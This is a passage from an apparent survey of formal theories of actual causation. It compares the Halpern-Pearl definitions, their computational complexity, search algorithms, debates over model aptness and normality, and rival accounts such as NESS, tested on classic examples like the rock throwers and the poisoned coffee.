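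The 2015 version needs no sufficiency clause, because if W has its actual values and we return X to its actual value, everything in the model is as it was and the outcome happens. Halpern and Pearl noted this in 2001.

### The loaded gun

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 version gets wrong. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads his own gun and shoots, and a prisoner dies. The equation for the death is D = (A and B) or C, and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. C's shot killed the prisoner, and A's loading B's gun played no part in the death because nobody fired that gun.

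Under the 2001 version, however, A's loading is a cause. If W contains B and C, and we suppose that B shot and C did not, the prisoner dies if A loaded the gun and lives if A did not, so clause (a) holds. Clause (b) also holds, because the prisoner dies when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, and there is no other variable between the loading and the death to return to its actual value.

The argument works only because it adds an imaginary shot by B while taking away C's shot. Taking away C's shot alone would have saved the prisoner, which is good evidence that C's shot killed him.

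The 2005 version prevents the trick by strengthening clause (b), which now also requires the outcome to happen if we make only some of the changes to W, whichever ones we choose. If we change C to 0 and leave B alone, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so clause (b) fails and A's loading is not a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) note in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that the 2005 clause gives more intuitive answers in program verification, where engineers want to know which part of the code made a program violate its specification.

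The problem does not arise in the 2015 version. C did shoot, so we cannot set C to 0, and the prisoner dies whether or not A loads the gun.

Imaginary settings can still produce counterintuitive results in the 2005 version. Halpern takes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, in which a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. With two candidates, only the 17 votes for the winner are causes of the victory. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the two votes for the runner-up become causes too under both the 2001 and 2005 versions.

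To see why, suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the result 9 to 2 to 8. If one of the runner-up's two supporters had also switched to the third candidate, the winner and the third candidate would have tied at 9. That person's vote for the runner-up keeps the winner ahead, so it counts as a cause. Under the 2015 version, we cannot move the eight voters because none of them actually voted for the third candidate. The runner-up's voters are therefore not causes, and each cause is a group of the winner's voters just large enough to overturn the result.

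### How the three versions are related

All three versions count every single-event but-for cause as a cause. Halpern also proves that any event that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause by itself under both earlier versions.

The disjunctive fire illustrates the proof. The lightning is part of the joint cause "L = 1 and MD = 1" under the 2015 version. To show that the lightning is a cause under the 2001 version, we put the match in W and set it to 0. There is then no fire without the lightning, so clause (a) holds. If clause (b) failed, the forest would not burn with the lightning but without the match. Removing the match while holding the lightning at its actual value would then prevent the fire, so the match alone would satisfy the 2015 test and the pair would not be minimal. Since the pair is minimal, clause (b) holds. The general proof uses the same contradiction for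 larger joint causes and for the subsets in each version of clause (b).

The converse is false, as the loaded gun and the election show.

| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when both throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw, when both throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning, when the fire also needs the match | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Lightning, when either is enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
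| Loading the gun that nobody fired | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A vote for the runner-up, with a third candidate | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

The 2015 version is therefore the strictest, which is sometimes a drawback. Halpern imagines two companies that dump pollutant into a river, 100 kilograms from company A and 60 from company B, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms are enough, the case has the same structure as the disjunctive fire, and the 2015 version counts the two companies only as a joint cause.

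The awkward case is when it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, so that company A's share is enough on its own but company B's is not. Under the 2015 version, only A is a cause, and B is not even part of one. Under the earlier versions, B's status depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could have dumped 50 kilograms, B is a cause, because its 60 kilograms would then have determined whether the fish died. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause.

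Halpern writes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, but he does not claim to know the right answer. He suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame for such cases. It is hard to see why B's contribution should depend on amounts that A never dumped, but it is also uncomfortable to say that B's 60 kilograms contributed nothing.

### How hard the test is to carry out

In the bottle example, we had to consider only four sets of variables to hold fixed, but each additional variable can double that number. Computer scientists sort problems by difficulty into complexity classes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

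NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Under the 2015 version, deciding whether a single event was a cause is in NP, because a witness is such a proof. Given the witness, we solve the equations once and check whether the outcome still occurs. Finding the witness is the hard part. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

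His proof takes a standard logic problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true, and turns it into a question about causes. The model has a variable X_0 whose value comes from the context, and variables X_1 to X_n that each copy X_0. Another variable, Y, is 1 if X_0 is 1 and the values of X_1 to X_n make the formula true. In the context where X_0 is 0, all the variables are 0.

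To test whether X_0 = 0 caused Y = 0, we change X_0 to 1. All the copies then become 1 as well, except those we hold at 0. Choosing which copies to hold is the same as choosing which variables in the formula are false, and Y becomes 1 only if that choice makes the formula true. A fast general method for identifying causes would therefore also give us a fast method for solving the puzzle.

Three more classes cover the remaining cases:

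- D1 combines an NP question with a question whose "no" answers are quick to check. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten members: there must be a group of ten, and there must be no larger group.
- Sigma-2 contains problems that ask whether there is a choice that survives every possible challenge.
- D2 combines a Sigma-2 question with the reverse of one, which asks whether every choice faces a challenge that defeats it.

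Checking a joint cause under the 2015 version is a D1 problem, because it requires finding a witness (AC2) and ruling out any smaller cause (AC3). The earlier versions lead to Sigma-2 problems, because a choice of W and its values must satisfy clause (b) for every subset.

| Version | Any cause, single or joint | Single events only |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Sigma-2-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
| 2005 | D2-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
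| 2015 | D1-complete | NP-complete |

Hopkins and, independently, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that every cause under the 2001 version is a single event, so the two entries for 2001 are the same. Eiter and Lukasiewicz also showed that the 2001 problem becomes NP-complete if every variable has only two values. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the 2005 results and showed that the 2005 problem remains D2-complete even with that restriction. The 2005 revision, which fixed the loaded-gun example, therefore made causes harder to check, and the 2015 revision made them easier.

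### Algorithms that search for causes

People who want an explanation usually need to find the causes, not just test one candidate. An exhaustive search has to consider changing each variable upstream of the outcome, holding it fixed or leaving it alone. With 14 such variables, there are 3^14, or about 4.8 million, combinations.

Woydt and colleagues' algorithm, TrAC, shortens this search by working backwards from the outcome that did not happen. For the bottle, it starts from the combinations of values that leave the bottle whole, then checks whether a candidate set of changed and held variables can lead to one of those combinations in the actual context. It does this without trying the alternative values of the cause one by one. Woydt and colleagues prove that TrAC finds every cause under the 2015 version and nothing else. In the worst case, the number of checks still grows as 3 to the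 power of the number of upstream variables. In their tests on random models with yes-or-no variables, TrAC was practical for up to 15 variables.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, use a beam search to find approximate answers faster. Their basic method tries changing one variable at a time, scores each change by how close it seems to come to preventing the outcome, and keeps only the most promising changes. It then extends each of these by changing one more variable or holding one fixed, and repeats the process. When a combination prevents the outcome, the changed variables are a candidate cause and the fixed ones are its witness. Keeping more combinations at each step gives better answers but takes longer.

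A second method, Iterative Sub-Instance (ISI), also uses the causal graph. In the bottle example, it starts with SH and BH, the two variables in the equation for BS, and finds that SH = 1 is a cause if BH stays at 0. Then it moves one step back from SH to ST, still holding BH at 0, and identifies Suzy's throw as a cause.

Reyd and colleagues tested both methods on an invented security breach in which several attackers try to steal a computer's master key. The model has 11 variables for each attacker plus three others, so with ten attackers it has 113. They scored each method from 0 to 100 by how closely the causes it found overlapped with the true causes.

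The beam search performed poorly with five or more attackers. ISI scored up to 90 points higher and needed 56% to 99% fewer evaluations of the model. With suitable settings, ISI found the complete set of causes in about 0.02 seconds for two attackers, 0.15 seconds for five and 1.23 seconds for ten. For a noisy version of the model, an added procedure spends more simulation runs on the combinations whose results are unclear. This reduced evaluations by up to 37%, and any drop in scores was less than 3%.

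These results may not extend to other models with 113 variables. Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that the security model suits ISI because its structure limits how many combinations the method has to follow up. They also ran tests on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables. A beam search that kept eight combinations and stopped after five steps returned exactly the right causes for 63% of them. Without approximations, ISI and the beam search both solved every model, and the beam search needed less computation where all the causes were single events.

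ISI also depends on having the right causal graph. Adding false arrows only made it slower, but deleting up to one true arrow per variable reduced the share of models it solved from 100% to 40%. When it is unclear whether one variable affects another, including the arrow is therefore safer than leaving it out.

Woydt and colleagues describe TrAC as the first method guaranteed to find all the causes. They write that the methods of Reyd and colleagues have no such guarantee, which is true of the approximate searches, but Reyd and colleagues also prove that ISI identifies exactly the right causes if it searches each step exhaustively.

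Both methods that Reyd and colleagues tested need a simulator or some other way to find out what would happen under any intervention. The beam search also needs a good scoring rule for the problem. Neither method handles continuous variables directly. Reyd and colleagues know of no real system that anyone has written down as a structural causal model with known actual causes, so they could test their methods only on invented systems.

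## How the choice of variables and judgements of normality change the verdict

All of these methods search a model whose variables somebody has already chosen, and that choice can change which throws count as causes of the bottle shattering. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) starts from a "naive" model with three variables, ST, BT and BS, and the equation BS = ST or BT. Suzy and Billy play the same role in it, like the lightning and the match in the disjunctive fire, so each throw is a cause by itself under the earlier definitions but only part of a joint cause under the 2015 one. Adding the variables SH and BH singles out Suzy's throw as the cause.

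The average effects are the same in both models if the throws have the same probabilities, because in both the bottle breaks if anyone throws.

| Variables | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw | Suzy's average effect | Billy's average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST, BT, BS | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ST, BT, SH, BH, BS | Cause | Not a cause | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Halpern calls a larger model a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if it has the same contexts and each old variable still responds in the same way when we set the other old variables. He proves that, in every context, any intervention on old variables then has the same effect on the other old variables in both models. An average causal effect depends only on the results of such interventions and the probabilities of the contexts, so a conservative extension cannot change it. But the test for an actual cause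 can hold the new variables fixed, so its result may change.

### A train and two tracks

Jenn McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* discusses a standard example in which the disagreement is about how to code a single fact. Someone pulls a lever that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. Both tracks lead to the station, and the train arrives. Did pulling the lever cause it to arrive?

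Suppose a person pulls a lever that sets a train's route. One model has a single variable for the route, with the values "left" and "right". The train arrives on either route, so no witness exists and pulling the lever is not a cause of its arrival.

Another model has a variable for each track. RT = F is 1 if a train is on the right-hand track, and LT = not F is 1 if one is on the left. The train arrives if RT or LT is 1. In the actual case, RT is 1 and LT is 0. If we set F to 0 and hold LT at its actual value of 0, neither track has a train and none arrives, so pulling the lever is now a cause under the 2015 definition. Its average effect on arrival is zero in both models.

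Most people accept the first model's verdict, because the train would have arrived anyway. McDonald points out that the choice between the models depends on what we treat as possible. A single train cannot be on both tracks, so "left" and "right" exclude each other and belong to one variable. If there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied, and two variables are legitimate. A second train is logically possible, so if logical possibility is the standard, the model with the less intuitive verdict is allowed. McDonald suggests that a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, which the modeller has to specify.

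### One equation, two stories

Halpern responds that an equation alone often fits two different stories, and that we need the extra variables to say which one we mean. In an example he takes from the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A seems irrelevant.

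Suppose instead that the lamp is on if at least one of the three positions is empty. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when two switches match, so the lamp's equation is the same. But the lamp is now on because no switch is at 0, and it seems reasonable to say that A's being at 1 helped cause that.

Halpern adds three variables to each story. In the first, they record for each position whether at least two switches are there. Moving A makes no difference to the two switches at −1, so A's position is not a cause. In the second story, the new variables record whether each position is empty. Moving A to 0 fills the empty position but vacates position 1, so the lamp stays on. If we also hold fixed the fact that position 1 was not empty, the lamp goes off, and A's position is a cause. (Halpern used the 2005 version here, but the 2015 version gives the same verdicts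 in both of these richer models.)

These variables need not correspond to any physical part of the lamp, but anyone who adds one has to allow interventions on it. In the second story, it must make sense to suppose that A leaves position 1 and the lamp behaves as though A had not, perhaps because of a faulty sensor.

Replacing a variable can change more than adding one does. Ned Hall describes a model in which B copies A, E copies D, and all four are 1. He then replaces A with X, which is 1 if A and D agree and 0 otherwise. B is now 1 exactly when X and D have the same value, so D becomes a but-for cause of B, a result Hall calls "plainly silly".

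Halpern replies with a story about a poll. In one version, Alice asks Betty which party she prefers and David asks Edward, so David's report does not affect what the pollsters record for Betty. In another, nobody asks Betty, but Xavier learns from Carol that Betty and Edward prefer the same party. The pollsters then have to infer Betty's preference from David's report on Edward, so that report is a cause of what they record for her.

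The reply is convincing for the poll, but it also limits the contrast between actual causation and average effects. Adding detail to a model leaves average effects unchanged, but changing what the variables stand for can alter them. David's report, for example, has no average effect on Betty's entry in the first story but usually has one in the second.

### What makes a model apt

A modeller might keep adding variables until the preferred verdict appears. Halpern concedes that the choice of variables can be abused in this way, and he gives an example. He starts with two unrelated events, A = 1 and B = 1. He adds a variable X = 1 and changes the equation for B so that B is also 0 when A and X are both 0. Under the 2005 version, A is now a cause of B, with X = 0 in the witness. He then adds a variable Y that copies X, and adjusts the equation for B so that A is no longer a cause. Repeating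 these two steps makes the verdict alternate forever, even though every model is a conservative extension of the one before and the average effect of A on B is always zero. Under the 2015 version, A instead alternates between being part of a joint cause and not being part of one.

Philosophers therefore look for criteria that make a model *apt*, or suitable for reading off what caused what. McDonald reviews the main proposals:

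| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The equations and actual values are true of the case | May depend on background possibilities |
| Exclusivity and exhaustivity | Each variable has exactly one of its values at a time | Same |
| Distinctness | Different variables stand for independent things | Same, as with the train |
| Serious possibilities | The model includes only alternatives worth taking seriously | Someone has to decide which these are |
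| Intrinsic properties | Variables describe things in themselves, not their relations to other things | Excludes becoming a widow, which can make someone sad |
| Stability | Adding or removing variables does not reverse a verdict | Most philosophers want it to follow from some other criterion |

Only the first three rows have general support. The criterion of serious possibilities would solve a familiar problem about omissions. If the Queen had watered your plants, they would have lived, so by the but-for test her failure to water them is a cause of their death. We can exclude her failure by saying that her watering them was never a serious possibility. But if our interests determine which possibilities are serious, they also help determine what caused what.

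McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes that an apt model must include every variable that *partially mediates* between two others, a criterion that does not mention anyone's interests. A variable partially mediates between two others if it carries some but not all of the first one's influence on the second.

This works well for the bottle. Suppose we add only BH to the naive model, with BH = BT and not ST, and BS = ST or BH. Suzy's throw then affects the bottle both directly and through BH, by stopping Billy's rock from hitting. BH is therefore a partial mediator, so the naive model, which omits it, is not apt. Once we include BH, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. We can leave out SH, which only passes on the effect of her throw.

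### Two cases with the same equations

A richer model helps only if the added detail makes the equations differ. A more serious challenge comes from pairs of cases with the same equations and actual values that still seem to differ in what caused what.

One case in the pair is *early preemption*, where the backup never starts. Suzy throws her rock and breaks the bottle. Billy does not throw, but he would have if Suzy had not. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break.

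The other is a pattern that Hall calls a "short circuit", in which an event creates a threat to an outcome and also blocks that threat. Suppose an assistant puts an antidote in the king's coffee. The cook, who wants to frighten everyone but not kill anyone, then adds a poison that the antidote neutralises. He would not have added it without the antidote. The king drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the king to survive, because without it he would not have been in danger.

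| Variable | Equation | Actual value | Early preemption | Short circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Set by the context | 1 | Suzy throws | The assistant adds the antidote |
| Y | Not X | 0 | Billy throws | The cook adds no poison |
| Z | X or Y | 1 | The bottle breaks | The king survives |

If we set X to 0 and hold Y at 0, Z becomes 0. The 2015 definition therefore counts both the throw and the antidote as causes. Any other test that uses only the equations and the context must also give the same verdict on both. If most people are right about both cases, the equations and the context are not enough to determine actual causation.

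We could resist this conclusion by saying that people are wrong about one of the cases, or that the model is not apt for one of them, even though everything it implies is true. McDonald reports that philosophers have generally taken the second option. They disagree about what an apt model needs, and the most popular answer is information about what is normal.

### Ranking situations by normality

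Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) adds a ranking of worlds by normality to the model. A *world* is a full assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. "Normal" can mean typical or in keeping with a moral or social rule. A witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one.

Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007) contains the usual illustration. An assassin plans to poison a man's coffee but decides not to. The man's bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the man drinks it and survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause his survival, since there was no poison. But he survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, which is the same equation as in the naive model of the bottle, so the antidote is a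 cause under the 2005 version.

The witness for the antidote being a cause is a world in which the assassin uses the poison, the bodyguard does nothing and the man dies. Poisoning people's coffee is not normal, so this world ranks as less normal than the actual one and is excluded as a witness. The antidote then no longer counts as a cause. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a society where poisoning was common or accepted. This account implies that we should, even if every equation stayed the same.

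The ranking can also separate early preemption from the short circuit. In the witness for Suzy's throw, neither she nor Billy throws, which is normal. In the witness for the antidote, the cook poisons a cup that contains no antidote. That seems less normal than what he actually did, although the comparison takes some judgement because the coffee is poisoned in both worlds.

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to explain disagreements about causes. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been different or the neighbour had watered them. Yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others include the neighbour. The two groups could agree on all the equations and disagree only about whether neighbours normally water each other's flowers.

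A normality ranking also limits the alternation that Halpern constructed. He proves that adding variables cannot turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause if it is abnormal for those variables to depart from the values their equations give them in the actual context. Adding variables can still turn a cause into a non-cause, as it did with Billy's throw under the 2005 version. Halpern defends the assumption about abnormality by arguing that most features we have not noticed would matter only in very unusual circumstances, but he admits that the assumption is strong.

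The assumption causes trouble if we combine it with the 2015 definition. Every witness for Suzy's throw in the five-variable model overrides the equation for BH. If such overrides are abnormal, we lose those witnesses, and her throw is not a cause by itself. Setting both throws to 0 still keeps the bottle intact without overriding the equations for SH or BH, so Billy's throw is again part of a joint cause with Suzy's. The 2005 definition avoids this because it lets us set BT to 0, which gives Suzy's throw a witness where nobody throws. The first part of *Causal Models and Metaphysics* describes alternatives to ranking worlds, such as ranking contexts or, as in Gallow's theory, labelling the values of variables as default or deviant.

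### The professor and the pens

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgements is an experiment that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. They told 18 philosophy students about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway, despite the receptionist's reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

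The students rated two statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 2.2 for the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 for the statement that the assistant did.

The problem arose only because the professor and the assistant both took a pen, so each act is a but-for cause. If professors and assistants take pens equally often, the two acts also have the same average effect. In the story, both groups regularly take pens, so the difference in ratings probably reflects the rule rather than how common each act was.

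Halpern and Hitchcock can account for this by grading causes according to how normal their most normal witness is. The witness for the professor's act is a world where he follows the rule and only the assistant takes a pen. The witness for the assistant's act is a world where only the professor takes one, which is less normal. The professor's act is therefore the better cause, although both are causes.

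The study was small and used only one story, and the students may have taken "caused the problem" to mean "was to blame for the problem". It shows that a rule can affect what people say about causes, but it doesn't settle whether rules belong in a definition of causation.

### Should a definition include norms?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Cause Without Default* (2017) that accounts of actual causation do not need norms. They think cases like the bodyguard's seem to require norms only because the models leave out too much, and that an apt model must include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. They also find it psychologically implausible to build norms into causation. Norms influence which alternatives come to mind in many kinds of thinking, so they could bias our causal judgements without being part of what those judgements are about.

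The bodyguard case supports them. We can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so that the man survives if there is no poison or if the antidote neutralises it. There was no poison to neutralise, so the antidote is not a cause of his survival, and we get this result without a normality ranking. Halpern himself says this is arguably the better solution.

McDonald agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer about norms but objects that they do not explain which structure is essential. The rule about partial mediators is meant to explain this. Neutralisation is a partial mediator, because poison can affect the man's survival both by killing him and by setting off the reaction that makes it harmless. The rule therefore requires the model to include neutralisation, the variable that gives the right answer.

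Adding the same variable does not help with the short circuit, because there the antidote really did neutralise some poison. If we remove the antidote and hold the poison fixed, nothing neutralises the poison and the king dies, so the antidote is still a cause under the 2015 definition. The richer model no longer has the same equations as early preemption, so some other test might distinguish the two. But anyone who keeps the 2015 definition and shares most people's judgement that the antidote is not a cause needs something besides a more detailed model.

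Halpern gives further reasons for keeping norms. One is Livengood's example of a district where the Republican candidate wins by a huge margin and Jack and Jill both stay at home. Jill usually votes Democrat but is disgusted by the process, while Jack usually votes Republican and knows he isn't needed. A simple model treats their abstentions alike, since either of them could have voted Democrat. If the model also ranks possibilities by normality, Jill's abstention is the better cause of the Republican victory, because a Democratic vote from Jack would have been much stranger. Halpern also notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace a ranking.

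McDonald raises two more objections to using norms. Moral rules, social conventions and statistical frequencies can all make something normal, and a complete theory would have to say which of them count and what to do when they conflict. If a department's rules about pens help determine what caused the receptionist's problem, causation depends partly on what people think. McDonald also cites the philosopher Tomasz Wysocki, who argues that adding norms does not solve the problem of cases with the same equations.

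Halpern and Hitchcock can accept much of the point about independence. They hold that once we have chosen suitable variables, there is an objective fact about which equations are correct, and they leave it to others to decide which norms should matter. On that view, it is an objective fact that a pen would have been left if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one. Norms affect the answer only when we ask which of the two caused the problem.

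## Competing definitions of actual causation

Actual causation has no agreed definition, whereas statisticians agree on what an average causal effect is, even though they argue about how to estimate it. *Counterfactual Spaces* points out that every existing framework defines general causation precisely, while work on actual causation has gone through two decades of definitions, counterexamples and new definitions. Under most rivals to the Halpern-Pearl definitions, as under those definitions themselves, Suzy's throw broke the bottle when she and Billy both threw. But the rival definitions test for different things, so they give different results in other cases.

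### Dependence along one path

In 2001 Christopher Hitchcock proposed testing one causal path at a time. A path is a chain of variables in which each one appears in the equation for the next. To test a path from X to Y, we hold every variable off the path at its actual value, change X, and see whether Y changes. Under his definition, X = x is a cause of Y = y if Y changes for at least one path.

Suzy's throw has a path to the bottle through SH. If we hold BT at 1 and BH at 0 and then set ST to 0, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's only path runs through BH. If we hold SH at 1, the bottle breaks whether or not he throws, so his throw is not a cause.

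The 2015 Halpern-Pearl version also holds variables at their actual values, but it lets us choose which ones. Hitchcock's test requires us to hold every variable off the path, so it can miss a cause that works through two paths at once. Suppose Billy stays home and Suzy decides to throw two rocks, one with each hand, and either rock would break the bottle. Without her decision neither rock would hit, so the decision is a but-for cause. But to test the path through her left hand, we have to hold the right-hand rock as a hit, and then the bottle breaks whatever she decides. The right-hand path fails for the same reason, so on this test her decision did not cause the bottle to break.

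Hitchcock also described a weaker test, in which we may change the values of off-path variables if everything on the path stays the same. We can then suppose that the right-hand rock missed, and Suzy's decision counts as a cause. But the weaker test brings back the problem of the loaded gun, because we can suppose that B shot and C did not without changing anything on the path from A's loading to the death.

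Ned Hall's 2007 H-account also requires the events on the path to keep their actual values. Suppose two people vote for a motion that needs only one vote to pass. If the model contains only the votes and the result, each vote is a cause under this account, because if we remove the other vote, the motion still passes and now depends on the vote that remains.

If we add a machine that counts the votes, so that M = V1 + V2 and the motion passes if M is at least 1, neither vote is a cause under the H-account any longer. Testing whether one vote is a cause requires setting the other to 0, but this changes M from 2 to 1, which the H-account forbids because M is on the path. If we leave the other vote in place, the motion passes regardless of the vote being tested. It is hard to see why a counting machine should matter. Hall concluded that accounts of this kind need to distinguish a system's default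 states from departures from them.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright's *NESS* test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is an alternative to the but-for test in law. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) describes a cause under this test as a member of a set of conditions that actually held and were sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. If lightning strikes a forest and someone also drops a lit match, and either is enough to burn the forest down, then each counts as a cause. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, each is only part of a cause.

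Halpern objected in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the test looks formal but never defines "sufficient". If "sufficient" only means that the outcome always follows, Billy's throw would be a cause of the bottle breaking even when Suzy's rock hit it first, because the bottle breaks whenever he throws.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) uses structural models to distinguish six kinds of sufficiency and two kinds of necessity, which combine into twelve definitions of actual causation. Several of these are equivalent to each other, and one is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition.

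The definition he prefers starts from *direct sufficiency*. X = x is directly sufficient for Y = y if setting X to x guarantees that Y is y, whatever values all the other variables have. Several such guarantees can form a chain, and the variables in the chain make up a network. X = x is then a cause of Y = y if two things are true:

- Together with some set of other actual facts, X = x is sufficient for Y = y along a network.
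- With X at some other value, the same facts are not sufficient for Y = y along any part of that network.

Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle breaks. If she does not throw, there is no such guarantee along the same network, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not guarantee that his rock hits, because Suzy's rock may have hit first. We could add the fact that Suzy's rock hit, but then the set is sufficient for the bottle to break without Billy's throw.

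This approach also handles a case that Rosenberg and Glymour use against the 2015 version in their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. A gang leader orders an obedient follower to join him in a murder. Both shoot at once, and either shot would kill. The follower shoots if and only if the leader does. If X is the leader's shot, Y the follower's shot and Z the death, the equations are Y = X and Z = X or Y.

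If the leader had not acted, neither would have shot, so the leader is a but-for cause. The follower is not a cause, because the leader's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Nor is the follower part of a joint cause, because the leader satisfies the test alone, so the pair is not minimal. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result" but report that Halpern accepts it. Under Beckers's definition, the follower is a cause because his shot was directly sufficient for the death.

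Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a case that his 2021 definition gets wrong. Billy throws, Suzy does not, and the bottle breaks. Intuitively, Suzy's not throwing is not a cause of the bottle breaking. The definition gives this result in the five-variable model, because if she had thrown, her own rock would have guaranteed a broken bottle. The result changes when the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, so that her rock hits only if she throws and her aim is good. Her throwing then no longer guarantees a hit, but her not throwing, together with Billy's throw, still guarantees that his rock hits. Under the definition, her not throwing therefore becomes a cause, merely because the model now includes the possibility that she misses.

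### When the absence would have done as well

In early preemption, Suzy throws and the bottle breaks, and Billy would have thrown only if she had not. Beckers and Joost Vennekens denied in 2018 that Suzy's throw was a cause. On their view, an event is not a cause if its absence would also have produced the outcome, and Suzy's not throwing would have made Billy throw and break the bottle.

Their view is consistent, since it gives the same verdict on the short circuit and on Suzy's throw, which have the same equations. On their view, the antidote did not cause the king to survive in the short circuit. The drawback is that Suzy's throw also did not cause the bottle to break, even though hers was the only rock anybody threw. Under Beckers's 2021 definition, both are causes, since each is directly sufficient for its outcome.

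Holger Andreas and Mario Günther separate the two cases by removing information about what happened until the equations leave open whether the outcome occurs. They then put the candidate cause back and check whether the outcome follows. The outcome must still follow if we also set any of the other variables to their actual values. A further condition excludes events whose absence would bring about the outcome in the same way.

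If we know nothing about who threw, the bottle may be broken or whole. Once we add back the fact that Suzy threw, we can infer that the bottle broke, whatever other facts we add. We can infer the same from Billy's throw, until we add the fact that his rock did not hit. The outcome is then open again, because we have removed the information about Suzy. So only Suzy's throw counts as a cause.

If a train reaches the station by either track, it arrives however the lever is set. No removal of information leaves its arrival open, so pulling the lever did not cause it. Similarly, in early preemption, Suzy's throw is not a cause if the model makes Billy certain to throw whenever she does not. But if we add a variable for whether Billy is ready to throw, the outcome can be open, because the bottle would survive if he were not ready and Suzy did not throw. Her throw is then a cause. Adding a matching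 variable for whether the cook is inclined to use poison does not change the result for the antidote, because the king survives either way.

Andreas and Günther concede that their test still counts the bodyguard's unneeded antidote as a cause, because that case has the same equations as the disjunctive fire. They suspect that models need to distinguish events from absences, rather than include information about what is normal.

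The table compares the tests on five cases. "Path" is Hitchcock's original test, "NESS" is Beckers's 2021 definition and "Removal" is Andreas and Günther's.

| Candidate cause | 2015 version | Path | H-account | NESS | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when both throw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw, when both throw | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lightning, when a match is also enough | Part of a cause | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
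| Suzy's decision to throw two rocks | Cause | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The lever, with a variable for each track | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause | No |

### Verdicts that survive a change of model

In 2021, J. Dmitri Gallow proposed a theory under which removing an inessential variable from a model must not change whether one event counts as a cause of another. To meet this requirement, he labels the values of variables as default or deviant and treats a cause as something that transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. Andreas and Günther grant that his theory gives the right answers about switches, preemption and overdetermination.

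Even with this requirement, some models of a case are better than others. The three-variable rock model represents Suzy and Billy in the same way, so it leaves out something essential on any theory that singles out Suzy as the cause. Gallow's theory is also open to the dispute about norms, since a neighbour's failure to water the flowers can transmit deviant behaviour only if we label that failure deviant.

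### Causes in chancy models

So far the context has determined everything else. Halpern preserves this when chance is involved by moving the chance into the context. A chancy model becomes a probability distribution over deterministic settings, so we can ask how probable it is that one event caused another. Rosenberg and Glymour apply this to the gang, with a follower who obeys with probability p. Under the 2015 version, neither his shooting nor his refusal is a cause of the death, so the probability that he caused it is zero for every value of p.

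In his 2025 paper, Beckers puts the chance into the equations instead. An equation may give a set of possible values, such as {0, 1} for whether a patient recovers after a treatment that sometimes works. Counterfactuals then concern what *might* have happened. A variable keeps its actual value if its inputs stay the same, but if they change, it may take any value its equation allows.

Under his new definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome might have been different without it, either in the original model or in a permitted simplification. We simplify a model by deleting an arrow from one variable to another and letting the second variable take any value that the first could have given it. A deletion is permitted only if the first variable then no longer influences the second by any route, and every counterfactual dependence that holds in the actual case remains.

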